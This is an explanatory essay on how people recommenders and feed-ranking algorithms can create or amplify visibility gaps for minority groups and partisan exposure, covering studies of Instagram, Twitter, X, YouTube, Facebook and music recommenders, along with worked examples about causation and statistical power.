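The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018) describes the rules for both versions of the model. Without suggestions, the network grows much as it did with students and mentors, and r (the minority's share of newcomers) and ρ (the chance of accepting someone from the other group) mean the same as before. The main difference is in how a newcomer finds someone to consider. With probability η, the newcomer considers a member picked uniformly at random. Otherwise, the newcomer picks someone at random and copies one of that person's ties, which favours members with many ties.

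In the second version, a share ζ of new ties still form this way. For the rest, the software takes a two-step random walk from one member, following one of that member's ties at random and then one of the next person's, and suggests whoever it reaches. Users have the same preference for their own group when they respond to suggestions.

In the earlier network of five friends, a walk starting at Dana moves to Eli or Farah with equal probability. From Eli it moves to Dana or Goran, and from Farah to Dana, Goran or Hana, again with equal probability. The walk ends at Goran five times in twelve, at Dana five times in twelve, and at Hana twice in twelve. Hana's chance is less than half of Goran's, but it is better than under the recommender that ranked people by shared friends, which never showed her.

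In both versions, each group's ties again follow a power law, and the group with the higher exponent thins out faster towards the top. Stoica (2020), in *Inequality in graph algorithms*, gives the theorem as an ordering of four exponents:

minority with suggestions > minority without > 3 > majority without > majority with suggestions

This holds whenever r is between 0 and ½ and ρ is between 0 and 1. Suggestions make well-connected people rarer in the minority and more common in the majority. The minority's share of all ties also falls further below its share of the population.

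The ordering doesn't show how large the change is. In the earlier example with r = 0.3 and ρ = 0.7, the two exponents differed by 0.24, and the minority made up 9% of people with at least 1,000 ties. If suggestions widened the difference to 0.34 (an invented figure), that share would fall to between 5% and 6%.

A two-step walk can favor each group's own members without reducing the minority's overall share of suggestions. Take 100 people, 30 of them in the minority, who each have 20 ties. Each majority member has 17 ties inside the majority and 3 outside it, and each minority member has 13 inside the minority and 7 outside it. A walk ends at a minority member 22.5% of the time if it starts from a majority member, and 47.5% of the time if it starts from a minority member. Both groups therefore see their own members more often than their shares of the population would predict (77.5% against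 70% for the majority, and 47.5% against 30% for the minority). Over the whole network, though, the minority gets 30% of the suggestions, which matches its share of the population.

A minority loses visibility once its members have fewer ties than others, because a random walk reaches people roughly in proportion to their ties. If the minority makes up 30% of members but holds 27% of the ties, it gets about 27% of the suggestions. Suppose that when people choose on their own, half of their choices are uniformly random and the rest follow ties. The minority then makes up 28.5% of the people they consider. Suggestions lower this share because they follow popularity more closely than people's own choices do. Users then favour their own group among the people suggested, so the minority's share of ties drops again, and the next suggestions start from the lower figure.

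### Women on Instagram

Stoica and colleagues also examined data from 2014 and 2015 on about 550,000 Instagram users, 54% of them women. Instagram had not yet introduced suggested accounts. The ties in this network are likes and comments, so they show whose pictures people responded to rather than whom they followed (Stoica, 2023, *Diagnosing Algorithmic Inequality in Social Networks*).

The researchers then ran two recommenders on the data, the two-step walk and the Adamic–Adar index. The index counts the contacts that two people share and gives more weight to those with few ties. Nobody on Instagram saw these suggestions. The results show whom two standard methods would have suggested, but not whom Instagram's own feature later suggested or how many users would have accepted the suggestions.

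Martineau (2018), in *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women*, a news release from Columbia University, gives these figures:

| Group of users | Women's share |
|---|---|
| Whole sample | 54% |
| At least 10 ties | 48% |
| At least 10 suggestions from Adamic–Adar | 36% |
| At least 10 suggestions from the two-step walk | 30% |

The release describes the last three figures as the percentage of women who reached the mark. They are almost certainly women's share of everyone who reached it, because its figures for men and women with at least ten ties, 52% and 48%, add up to 100%.

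The fall from 48% to 30% overstates the walk's effect. According to Martineau, an account needed at least 320 ties to be in the top 0.1% for engagement. The matching cut-offs for suggestions appear to be 23 with Adamic–Adar and 12 with the walk. Ten suggestions from the walk therefore put an account near the very top, far higher than ten ties would. Women's share was already falling towards the top before any suggestions were made, so some of the drop comes from looking at a more select group.

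Comparing the top 0.1% by ties with the top 0.1% by suggestions would avoid this problem. For suggestions, women's share seems to have been 26% with Adamic–Adar and 28% with the walk. For ties, the accounts conflict. Martineau puts women at 54% of the top 0.1% and NYU Journalism's *How algorithms pick winners and losers* at 52%, but Stoica writes in the 2020 slides that men get most of the high degrees despite being the minority. The simulated recommenders clearly favoured men at the top, but how much they added to the existing gap there is less certain.

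### Why a majority can hit the ceiling

Women were the majority in this sample, so the theorem, which concerns a minority, doesn't explain their losses. If men and women had favoured their own group equally, women should have done better towards the top.

Men were 1.2 times as likely to like or comment on men's photos as on women's, while women were 1.1 times as likely to like or comment on other women's photos as on men's. According to The Morning Paper, men's stronger preference remained after the researchers allowed for how much people posted. That adjustment doesn't rule out differences in what they posted. One reader objected in the comments that the suggestions might be fair because people follow accounts for good pictures.

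The difference between 1.2 and 1.1 hardly matters on average. If it applies to every pair of users, women would receive about 53% of likes and comments, slightly less than their 54% share of the population. But it could matter more among users with the most ties. Under the previous section's growth formulas, adapted to unequal preferences, a woman gains ties about 3% more slowly than a man who already has the same number. Women would then be 51.5% of people with at least 10 ties, 48% of those with at least 100 and 44% of those with at least 1,000.

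A small asymmetry can turn a majority into a minority at the top, even without a recommender. The majority's actual share fell more steeply, reaching 48% at only ten ties, so something else probably contributed.

Adding suggestions then widens the existing gap, whichever group it favours. In the 2023 tutorial, Stoica shows that the order of the exponents reverses when the smaller group is sufficiently more homophilic than the larger one. The smaller group then does better at the top, and suggestions increase its advantage. On Instagram, that group was men. Minority status is therefore a poor guide to which group loses, because the outcome depends on both the groups' relative sizes and which one favours its own more strongly.

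### What happened when Twitter began suggesting accounts

Twitter launched its "Who to Follow" feature on 30 July 2010 and gave it to all users within about a week. In *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, Su, Sharma and Goel (2016) compared the four weeks before the launch with the four weeks after. New follows rose about 22%, from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day. The feature very likely caused the increase, because the jump was sudden and Twitter released no other major product then.

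Twitter accounts of every size gained followers faster than before. The rate rose by roughly 15% for accounts with up to 10,000 followers and by 50% for those with at least 100,000. This is a stronger kind of evidence than the Instagram study offers, because Twitter's users saw the suggestions and responded to them.

Su and colleagues found three reasons for the uneven gains. One is that friend-of-friend suggestions favour people with many followers in direct proportion. In a random directed network, they prove that

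P(a walk from i suggests j) ≈ followers of j ÷ total number of follows

so an account with 10,000 followers gets about 100 times as many suggestions as one with 100.

Without suggestions, an account with 100 times as many followers as another gains more new ones, but fewer than 100 times as many. Suppose the small account normally gains 10 followers a month and the large one gains 400. If suggestions add followers in proportion to the number each account already has, one extra follower for the small account means about 100 for the large one. This raises the small account's monthly gain by 10% and the large one's by 25%.

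People were also much more likely to accept a suggestion when the account was popular, perhaps because they recognized the name, and this widened the gap further. The acceptance data came from October 2015 because Twitter no longer had the 2010 records, but the researchers think the difference in dates is unlikely to affect the pattern.

They also describe an earlier study of SocialBlue, a social network inside IBM, in which Daly and colleagues split users into groups of about 600 and gave each group suggestions from a single algorithm. The friend-of-friend method again gave popular users more than their share.

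Su and colleagues' result shows how Twitter's suggestions could have deepened a glass ceiling, but not that they did, because the study did not examine gender or any other group. If famous accounts and small accounts each gain 1,000 followers a day in total, and a minority gets 15% of the followers going to famous accounts and 30% of those going to small ones, it gets 450 of 2,000 new followers, or 22.5%. If the two totals then rise by 50% and 15%, as on Twitter, the minority gets 570 of 2,650, or 21.5%. Its share falls even though all its members gain followers faster and the software uses no information about groups.

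### Which minorities lose, and under which algorithms

Software that ranks people can make a minority less visible even if nobody accepts a suggestion. Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, tested PageRank and Twitter's Who to Follow on simulated networks of 2,000 people. PageRank, on which Google built its search engine, scores a member by how often an endless random walk along the network's ties would reach them, so a tie from a high-scoring member counts for more.

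Ties in these networks go one way. Each group has its own homophily, on the same scale as in the model by Karimi and colleagues, where 0.5 means no preference. The researchers compared the minority's share of the top 5%, the top 10% and so on with its share of the network, then averaged the differences.

The majority's preference had the largest effect on the minority's visibility. When the majority favoured its own members, both methods usually under-represented the minority near the top of the ranking. For example, a minority of 10% was under-represented when the majority's homophily was at least 0.7 and at least as high as the minority's own. When the majority had no preference, the ranking was roughly proportional, and when it favoured the minority, the minority was over-represented.

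If a ranking under-represented the minority in the top 5%, it usually kept doing so until the list covered most of the network, and in one case it still did at the top 80%. An employer who reads 200 profiles instead of 50 would therefore see more minority candidates but not a much fairer share of them.

Espín-Noboa and colleagues suggest that minority members can sometimes rise by following more people or by favouring one another more, provided the majority is also homophilic. This seems to contradict the "homophily trap" in *Stronger together?*, in which ties inside a small minority reduced its visibility. The models differ in what a tie inside the group replaces. In the trap, it replaces a tie between a minority member and a majority member, which counted for both. In a directed network, when a minority member follows another minority member instead of a majority celebrity, the minority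 gains a follower the majority would have had, and majority members remain as free to follow the minority as before.

A ranking of a fixed network leaves out the feedback loop. Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022), in *Link recommendations*, simulated this loop with five algorithms on networks of 1,000 people, usually with a 30% minority:

- Personalized PageRank suggests the people whom random walks from the user reach most often.
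- Who to Follow picks a small circle of accounts close to the user and suggests people whom the circle follows.
- The two-hop method counts the two-step paths from the user to each candidate.
- The common-followed method suggests people who follow many of the same accounts as the user.
- Node2Vec gives each member an embedding based on their place in the network and suggests the nearest member.

In each of 30 rounds, everyone followed the top suggestion and dropped one existing tie at random. The researchers then measured the minority's share of the top 10% by PageRank. The first three methods behaved much alike:

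| Preferences at the start | Minority's position at the start | Effect of the first three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups favour the other group | Over-represented | Loses visibility |
| Only the majority favours its own | Under-represented | Little change |
| Only the minority favours its own | Over-represented | Little change |
| Both favour their own equally strongly | Under-represented | Loses visibility |
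| Both favour their own, the minority more strongly | Over-represented | Can gain |

When both groups favour the other group, the minority starts with an advantage because it has the attention of a much larger majority, and suggestions reduce that advantage. When both groups favour their own equally, the minority starts at a disadvantage, and suggestions increase it. Only the second case looks like the glass ceiling that Stoica and colleagues describe.

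Where the table shows little change, the suggestions mostly pointed to the group that people already favoured, so they left the imbalance in place. An audit that measured only change would miss this imbalance in a network where the majority favours its own, because the minority was under-represented from the start.

The common-followed method was the most erratic and could sharply raise or lower the minority's visibility. It lowered visibility most when the minority favoured its own members and the majority did not. Friend-of-friend methods showed almost the reverse pattern, in that a minority that strongly favoured its own members was comparatively safe.

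Of the five recommenders, Node2Vec changed the minority's visibility least. It was also the only one to spread followers more evenly; the other four made popular people more popular. Ferrara and colleagues call it a promising alternative, but when both groups favoured their own members, it gradually increased the share of ties inside each group. The minority could become more visible while having less contact with the majority. When each group preferred the other, Node2Vec also reduced the minority's visibility.

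Smaller minorities usually lost more visibility than larger ones when the majority favoured the minority. But when both groups favoured their own members, larger minorities lost more under the three friend-of-friend methods.

*Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems* (Fabbri, Croci and colleagues, 2021) simulated a similar loop but also varied how users decide which suggestions to accept. A minority ended up with more than its share of exposure if it strongly favoured its own members, and less if it didn't. According to Ferrara and colleagues, the paper also found that the minority's homophily affects how fast this disparity grows, while its relative size affects how large the disparity becomes. A short test could therefore miss a large effect that develops slowly.

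Across these simulations, friend-of-friend suggestions tend to help popular people, and homophily determines which group gains from this. The simulations are weaker evidence about any particular platform. Ferrara and colleagues used no real networks, everyone in their simulation accepted the top suggestion, and nobody formed a tie independently during the 30 rounds. Real platforms also base suggestions on far more than the pattern of ties. Finding out whether X's current suggestions harm a given minority would require measuring how strongly each group on X favours its own, and also testing X's software.

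### Gender on Twitter, in music and on LinkedIn

*Twitter's Glass Ceiling* (Nilizadeh and colleagues, 2016) compared users' visibility by the gender others would perceive from their profiles. Among less visible users, apparent women were somewhat more visible than apparent men, but among the most visible users, apparent men had the advantage. An average over all users could have hidden this reversal, because women's advantage at lower levels of visibility would partly offset their disadvantage at the top.

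This is good evidence of a ceiling on a live platform but poor evidence about its cause. Twitter had been suggesting accounts for years by then, so the data can't separate the effect of its suggestions from the effect of users' own preferences. Fame gained elsewhere could also produce the pattern. If most well-known politicians and footballers are men, men will dominate Twitter's top accounts regardless of its software.

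People's responses may also depend on someone's identity even when they have no bias about that person's work. *Authenticity and exclusion* (2024) considers scholars who use social media professionally. They may discuss their shared subject without regard to group, but respond more to people like themselves when the conversation turns to food, music or hobbies. A recommender that learns from all of these responses could show a minority scholar's research to fewer colleagues because those in the majority skipped the scholar's posts about cooking. Minority scholars could avoid this problem by posting nothing personal, but they would have to give up something their majority colleagues can do without losing visibility.

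Music recommenders raise the same issue, although they suggest artists rather than friends. Listeners may already favour men, and *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (2020) examines how far collaborative filtering adds to that preference. *Break the Loop* (Ferraro, Serra and Bauer, 2021) tested a widely used form of collaborative filtering on public listening records, in which about a quarter of the artists people played were women. On average, six or more men appeared before the first woman on the recommended list.

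That is later than one might expect, since the first woman would come fourth on average if each place had a one-in-four chance of going to a woman. But listeners who play almost no women may raise the average a lot. If women fill 45% of the places on half of the lists and 5% on the other half, they fill a quarter overall, yet the first woman comes 11th on average. So we can't tell from the first woman's average position alone how much the software added to listeners' own habits.

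In late 2025, women on LinkedIn reported that their posts reached more people after they changed their listed gender to male. LinkedIn replied that its systems do not use gender to decide how visible a post is. The reports and the reply could both be accurate if readers respond differently to a post when they think a man wrote it, and the ranking then shows it to more people because of those responses.

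Chance could also explain many of the reports. A post's reach varies greatly from week to week. If 200 women changed their listed gender and it made no difference, about 100 would still see their reach go up, and they would have much more reason to write about it than the others. Some women may also have changed their subject or style during the test, and a post about the experiment is likely to attract attention.

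A better test would recruit many accounts, including men who switch their listed gender to female, randomly choose which accounts switch and when, keep the posts comparable, and publish every result. Even then, finding no effect would show only that the gender field itself doesn't change reach. Women and men with equally good posts could still reach different numbers of people, because a ranking system can reproduce differences in whom people already follow and respond to.

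### Corrections and what they cost

Espín-Noboa and colleagues list three places where a developer can intervene: the candidates' scores, the algorithm that ranks them, and the finished list. To illustrate the last, suppose a user's screen has room for five suggestions. The five best candidates are all from the majority, and the user would accept them with probabilities of 30%, 28%, 26%, 24% and 22%. The two best minority candidates have probabilities of 21% and 15%.

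The original list produces 1.30 accepted suggestions on average. Reserving one place for the minority replaces the 22% candidate with the 21% one and lowers the average to 1.29, a loss of less than 1%. Reserving two places lowers it to 1.20, a loss of about 8%. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on how many good minority candidates the software has found.

Suggesting minority members in proportion to their numbers may still leave them with less than a proportional share of new ties. In a network with a 30% minority, suppose 30% of everyone's suggestions are minority members, and users accept their own group every time and the other group 70% of the time. The minority then gets only 27% of the new ties. To give it 30%, the software would have to raise its share of suggestions to about 33%, which would lower the overall acceptance rate from 87.4% to 87.0%. It is harder to decide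 whether a platform should show a group more often than its size warrants to offset users' own preferences.

Data on past behaviour can make such corrections seem to worsen suggestions more than they do. A system that has rarely shown minority candidates has little data on who would accept them, so it may underestimate their chances. A developer who tests a new list against old records would also count a good suggestion as a mistake if the user never had the chance to accept it.

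*Break the Loop* tested a correction that moves every male artist down the list by a fixed number of places. In a simulation of repeated rounds, listeners began to play more songs by women, and the recommender learned from this until it ranked women higher even before the correction. If real listeners respond the same way, a developer could reduce the correction over time. But the simulated listeners chose from whatever the list offered, and real listeners may skip songs they don't want.

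In the 2020 slides, Stoica reports a related case in which fairness can increase efficiency. An organization that wants to spread a message, such as health advice, must choose whom to tell first. Picking the best-connected people neglects the minority, since few of its members are among them. It can also waste effort, because many of them reach the same audience. Adding minority members reaches communities the message would otherwise miss.

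The calculation used a network of about 53,000 people with an 18.6% minority and strong homophily. One correction, which made the first group proportional to the population, spread the message further than ignoring groups did once the organization picked more than 11,286 people, or about 21% of the network. Another version, called diversity seeding, did so above 9,118 people, or about 17%. A campaign that contacts only a few hundred people would therefore lose some reach by choosing them more fairly.

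For people recommenders, the trade-off between the relevance of suggestions and a minority's visibility is mostly unmeasured. Ferrara and colleagues assumed that all five algorithms made equally relevant suggestions, so their results don't show whether users would accept as many from Node2Vec as from a friend-of-friend method. Amit Sharma, a Microsoft researcher quoted by Martineau, argued that platforms should stop optimizing a single number such as new friends added, but said the alternative was unclear. A platform could measure the trade-off by giving random groups of users different recommenders, as IBM did, and recording how many suggestions they accept and who gains connections.

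## Whether algorithms cause these patterns or reflect them

An algorithm causes a pattern if the pattern would be different without it, so the answer depends on what would replace the algorithm. Suppose 20% of the political posts in a woman's feed come from the opposing side. The algorithm narrows her feed compared with a chronological one, where the share would be 25%, or one the platform ranked for variety, where it would be 40%. But it broadens her feed compared with one she picked herself from a long list of posts, where the share would be 10%. One person can say that the algorithm narrows her feed and another that it broadens it, and both can be right if they are comparing it with different alternatives.

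### Four alternatives to the algorithm

Many experiments on feeds compare the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Grossmann (2023), in *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, interviewed Andrew Guess, who helped lead the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Guess said the team chose a chronological feed because the rule is simple, people understand it, and Facebook and Twitter used it before they ranked posts by engagement. Campaigners were also starting to propose it as a reform.

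By this comparison, Facebook's ranking did make feeds more one-sided, since the share of posts from like-minded sources fell when people switched to the chronological feed. On X in 2023, the algorithm showed Democrats more conservative posts than a chronological feed did. But when Gauthier and colleagues looked separately at posts by political activists, they found that the algorithm favoured each party's own side.

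Twitter made the same comparison on a much larger scale by keeping nearly two million daily active accounts on a chronological feed. According to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Twitter's ranking algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries covered.

An algorithm still has some influence on a chronological feed. In data from February 2023, *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* counts about 4,800 accounts that appeared in the chronological feeds of people who didn't follow them, compared with 7,400 that appeared in the feeds of people who did. The accounts in the first group appeared through retweets, and the people who retweeted them may have found them in an algorithmic feed.

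The result can also depend on the month. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch to a chronological feed, which raises engagement in only about a third of the months. The simulation treats people as followers of an account if they retweeted it the month before. Since people mostly retweet what a feed has shown them, this baseline probably reflects some of the old ranking too.

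A recommender can also be compared with what users would choose on their own. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that, by this comparison, YouTube's recommender made what people watched less partisan. A recommender could do this and still show more partisan content than a chronological list would, if users' own choices were more partisan still.

Studies of people recommenders usually compare them with organic growth. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025) simulates identical starting networks with and without recommendations, so any difference must come from the recommendations. Researchers studying a real platform can rarely do more than compare the weeks before and after a recommender's launch.

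The last alternative is a different algorithm. Piccardi and colleagues compared X's feed with versions that moved hostile posts up or down, and people's feelings about the other party changed. The comparison doesn't show what would happen with no ranking at all, but a platform has to put posts in some order. Christian Sandvig, writing for the Social Media Collective in 2015, complained that Facebook's researchers discussed the algorithm as if it were an element of nature, when the company could have designed it differently.

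Someone who wants to abolish ranking needs to compare it with a chronological feed, while an engineer who wants to improve it needs to compare it with another ranking. Neither comparison shows what share of these patterns the algorithm causes.

### Whether to count ranking or choice first

An invented feed shows why that share is so hard to calculate. A reader's friends share 100 stories from the other political side in a month, and ranking hides 40 of them. If she saw all 100, she would read 50 and skip 50. Suppose also that ranking takes no account of which stories she would read. The stories then divide like this:

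| | Ranking shows the story | Ranking hides the story |
|---|---|---|
| She would read it | 30 | 20 |
| She would skip it | 30 | 20 |

Suppose a user reads 30 of 100 stories and misses 70. If we count the effect of ranking first, since it happens before she chooses, ranking removes 40 stories and her choices remove another 30, so ranking accounts for 57% of the missed stories. If we count her choices first, she skips 50 stories and ranking removes 20 of the 50 she would have read, so ranking accounts for only 29%. The main cause therefore depends on the order of counting, even though the feed is the same.

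The two calculations differ in how they treat the 20 stories in the bottom right of the table, which ranking hid and she would have skipped anyway. Each calculation attributes all 20 to the cause it counts first. We could split them evenly, which would put ranking's share at 43%, but an even split is a convention that no data could show to be correct.

Real ranking does predict what people will read, which makes the problem worse. Suppose the prediction is perfect, so she would have skipped all 40 hidden stories anyway. She now reads 50 stories and misses 50. Ranking accounts for 40 of the 50 missed stories, or 80%, if we count it first, but none if we count it second.

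Comparing the share of stories that ranking hides with the share that readers skip, as Bakshy and colleagues did with Facebook's records, doesn't show whether ranking causes these patterns or reflects readers' choices. If a reader would skip 50 of 100 stories, a ranking that predicts her choices perfectly could hide 40 of those 50. She would then skip only 10 of the 60 she sees, or 17%. Her selectivity would look weak because ranking had already removed most of what she would have skipped.

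A safer method is to remove one cause at a time and see what changes. Without ranking, she would read 20 more stories in the first version of the example and no more in the second. These figures don't depend on which cause is counted first, but the separate effects don't always add up to the total she missed. In the first version, she would read 30 more stories if she stopped skipping them, so the two effects account for only 50 of the 70 she missed.

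The figure for stories read also omits headlines she would have seen but not opened. With perfect prediction, ranking hides no story she would have read, but it does hide 40 headlines from the other side. Sandvig argued that skipping a story is different in kind from having it hidden, since many Facebook users didn't know that the company filtered their feeds. In a footnote, Sandvig added that the user and the algorithm form a system with at least two feedback loops. If so, removing ranking for a month shows what ranking did that month, but her habits may still reflect the ranking of earlier years.

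### The argument that algorithms mostly reflect people

The argument that algorithms mostly reflect people has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What people see and read follows mostly from whom they follow and what they click on.
2. Removing the algorithm changes little.
3. If removing something changes little, it isn't the main cause.
4. So the algorithm isn't the main cause.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues defend a version of this for YouTube. They conclude that users' preferences play the dominant role in what people watch, and that popular accounts of manipulation by algorithms are overstated. Earlier research had found that people who watched several far-right videos in quick succession went on to watch more, possibly because YouTube overreacted to the burst. But when bots watched the same burst and then followed YouTube's recommendations, they ended up with less partisan videos than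 the real users had watched. The burst therefore seems to have reflected a change in the users' interests. The researchers also cite the closure of Parler, a right-wing social network, which had little effect on how much conspiratorial content its users consumed, because they found it elsewhere.

Bakshy and colleagues made a similar case about news on Facebook in 2015. Meta went further in 2023, when the first results of its election experiments appeared. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that there was "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful affective polarization". Hendrix (2023) called this a straw man in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, because it treats critics as if they thought social media was the sole cause. The word "alone" weakens the claim a great deal, since the claim would still be true if Meta's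 features caused half of the polarization and cable television caused the rest.

The second premise is more convincing for attitudes than for content. Gauthier and colleagues found that when X users switched the algorithm off, their feeds contained considerably more posts from news outlets on both sides and fewer from liberal activists, but their opinions stayed about the same. Facebook's chronological feed also changed what people saw and how long they stayed, without measurably changing their politics. So the argument works best as a claim about what people think, although its first premise is about what they see.

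The third premise does not always hold. A man who came to like olives because his flatmate kept buying them may still like them after the flatmate moves out. The flatmate caused the taste, even though the flatmate's departure did not change it.

### Follows, habits and learned tastes

X's algorithm may similarly have led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following in a chronological feed. If so, relying on the first premise means attributing some of the algorithm's effect to users. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that algorithms have more influence on what people see than researchers had believed.

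Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the algorithm's effect. After seven weeks, people who had stayed on the chronological feed were about two thirds as likely to follow a conservative account as people who had switched the algorithm on. So about two thirds of those who followed one after the switch would probably have done so anyway. People's own choices explain most of these follows, although the algorithm's share could grow over several years of suggestions.

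Switching off the ranking for a few months can't show what someone would be like if they had never had it, and it leaves the followed accounts in place. Experiments in which people leave a platform remove both. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018, in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. In another, from 2020, leaving lowered self-reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. The 2018 result fits the idea that followed accounts matter. But people who leave Facebook also lose their groups, their friends' posts and the adverts, and they have more time for other things, so the effect can't all be attributed to the algorithm.

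A related objection is that the system may have created some of the tastes it seems to reflect. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that recommenders can frustrate second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. For example, a man may watch poker videos until two in the morning while wishing he were less interested in them, but his clicks record only the interest.

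The paper also argues that recommendations can help people understand themselves by prompting them to question who they are, which partly answers the objection. People also get tastes from parents, friends and teachers, and nobody concludes that those tastes aren't really theirs. A preference someone learned from a recommender may still be their own, but we can't use it as evidence of what they would have liked without the recommender.

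One way to investigate is to show people what the system has inferred about them and let them change it. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, built a political news recommender that did this. Users could ask for more articles on a topic or from a particular political side. Compared with a traditional interface, it helped people realize that they were in a filter bubble, but its effects on what they read varied with their preferences. This mixed result doesn't fit the view that people stay in bubbles only because they can't see or change them, since the controls should then have led most people to read more broadly. It also doesn't fit the view that the bubbles are exactly what people want, since the controls should then have made little difference to anyone.

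### Effects on writers and whole networks

Experiments on individual feeds also miss any effect of ranking on what people write, the problem Milli and colleagues raised. In an invented example, 10% of political posts are angry before a platform introduces ranking. Writers then learn that angry posts reach more people, and a few years later 20% of the posts are angry. Ranking also moves angry posts up, so they make up 23% of what people see in the algorithmic feed. An experiment comparing this feed with a chronological one would find a difference of 3 percentage points, but the difference from a platform that had never ranked posts would be 13 points.

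The political scientist Kevin Munger made this objection in *Mark Zuckerberg Wants You To Think That His Algorithms are All-Powerful* in 2023, when the first Meta papers appeared. He praised the experiments' technical quality but argued that social media's largest effect by far is that of audience feedback on the people who produce content. Guess also told Grossmann that the experiments didn't test effects on politicians, journalists and other elites.

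The size of this effect is much less certain than its existence. Munger ranks it as the largest based on a model of supply and demand on social media, which the Meta experiments couldn't test. The direction is uncertain too. In 2020 Facebook's ranking showed people less political content than a chronological feed did, so a writer who wanted a bigger audience there might have done better to write about other topics.

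Researchers could measure more of these effects by assigning whole communities to different rankings. If everyone at one university had a chronological feed and everyone at another had an algorithmic one, student writers would have to adapt to the feed their classmates used. But an experiment with 50,000 people at 50 universities would have only 50 independent units, so it would miss many effects that could be detected by assigning 50,000 people individually.

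### Effects too small to detect

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For an experiment that splits N people into two equal groups, the smallest effect it has an 80% chance of detecting, in standard deviations, is roughly

smallest detectable effect = 5.6 ÷ √N

With 1,256 people, the number in Piccardi's experiment, the smallest effect researchers could reliably detect is 0.16 standard deviations. With the 23,377 people in the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources, it is 0.037. To detect an effect of 0.01, researchers would need about 314,000 people. Fewer would be enough if they adjusted for people's answers from before the experiment, because those explain much of the variation in the answers people give afterwards.

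If opinion on a question is evenly split and follows a bell curve, even a shift of 0.01 standard deviations moves about 0.4% of people across the middle, which is 800,000 people on a platform with 200 million users. Effects can also be larger in small groups without being apparent in the average. Guess pointed out to Grossmann that even 5% of a platform with more than 200 million users is a lot of people.

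*Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the experiments on a copy of YouTube, acknowledges practical limits to the effects that academic experiments can detect. In the X experiment, switching the algorithm on moved people's views by 0.12 standard deviations. Judging by the width of the confidence interval, this was about the smallest shift the study could reliably detect. If the true effect had been half as large, the study would have had less than a one in three chance of finding it.

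Low power can also exaggerate the effects that researchers find. In the X experiment, an estimate had to reach about 0.085 to count as statistically significant. If the true effect was 0.06, the study could have detected it only when chance made the estimate too large. The estimate of 0.12 may therefore be somewhat too high, even if the algorithm did move people's views.

Munger thinks it is absurd to assume that these platforms had no effect until somebody proves otherwise. That seems right, since a decade of use by billions of people probably changed something. But a study that couldn't have detected an effect of 0.01 is no more evidence for that effect than for an equal effect in the opposite direction. Studies can still rule out larger effects, as Nyhan's experiment on Facebook did for effects of 0.12 or more from its change to the feed. Anyone who thinks one-sided feeds have much larger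 effects would have to find them over longer periods, on writers or across whole networks, with separate evidence for each.

*What Did We Learn About Political Communication from the Meta2020 Partnership?* (Munger, 2025) describes a tension between precise statistical estimates and knowledge that applies broadly. The Facebook experiments measured with unusual precision how a particular change affected particular users over three months in 2020. A larger sample would have made the estimates more precise, but it would not have shown whether they applied to TikTok or to 2026.

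### Creating a glass ceiling or amplifying one

The same test applies to people recommenders. An algorithm creates a disparity if organic growth would produce none, amplifies it if organic growth would produce a smaller one, and reflects it if the disparity would be the same. Avin and colleagues proved that a network can develop a glass ceiling without any software, so the presence of one doesn't show that an algorithm created it.

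It can still amplify one without any data on gender. In an invented network, a minority makes up 30% of members, and its share of the most-followed accounts is:

| | Organic growth | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Users have no group preference | 30% | 30% |
| Users prefer their own group | 20% | 15% |

The suggestions do no harm when users have no group preference. When users prefer their own group, the minority loses 10 percentage points from that preference alone and another 5 when the software adds suggestions. Removing the suggestions would restore the 5 points, and removing the preference would restore all 15. The suggestions are therefore a cause of the additional loss, even though the software ignores gender and users' preferences do more damage.

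Researchers have not measured all of these shares on a live platform. Stoica simulated the suggestions on Instagram, and the study of Twitter's launch of account suggestions didn't cover gender. The two studies make amplification plausible, but they don't show how large it is for women or any other group.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* compares how often accounts appear in Twitter's engagement-ranked feed with how often one would expect from their follower counts. Left-leaning accounts appeared less often than expected and right-leaning ones more often. A similar comparison for women and men would show whether the feed widened the gap in followers, but not whether earlier suggestions had helped to create that gap, because the follower counts already include the effects of those suggestions.

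### How access to platforms limits the evidence

The comparisons researchers can make depend partly on what the companies allow. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) states that the outside researchers in its 2020 election project had full operational and intellectual independence and received no payment from the company.

Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism who observed the project for three years, called it "independence by permission". Wagner judged the outside academics' work trustworthy, but told Hendrix that Meta had paid for the study and hadn't given them raw data on individual users. Some academics wanted to design new feeds and test whether they reduced polarization, but Meta refused. The project could therefore compare Facebook's ranking with a chronological feed, but not with a new ranking designed to reduce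 polarization. Piccardi and colleagues later made such a comparison on X without the company's help.

Meta also refused one team data on who was connected to whom. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said that network data would have been possible and that another team was using a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding or whether Meta's staff had withheld something. Researchers need such data to study how a change to one person's feed spreads to others, which matters for the dispute over causes.

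Meta had some influence over which results came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they expected to show the smallest effects, and the academics agreed. There were also ordinary reasons to start there, since experiments were faster to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals. Still, the first four of 17 planned papers led to headlines suggesting that Facebook wasn't to blame for the state of politics, while most of the research was unfinished.

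Researchers who work without a platform's help have other problems. Gauthier and colleagues say that X's cooperation would have allowed a larger sample and a direct check on which feed each participant used. They could make that check only for participants who installed the browser extension, 89% of whom were on their assigned feed.

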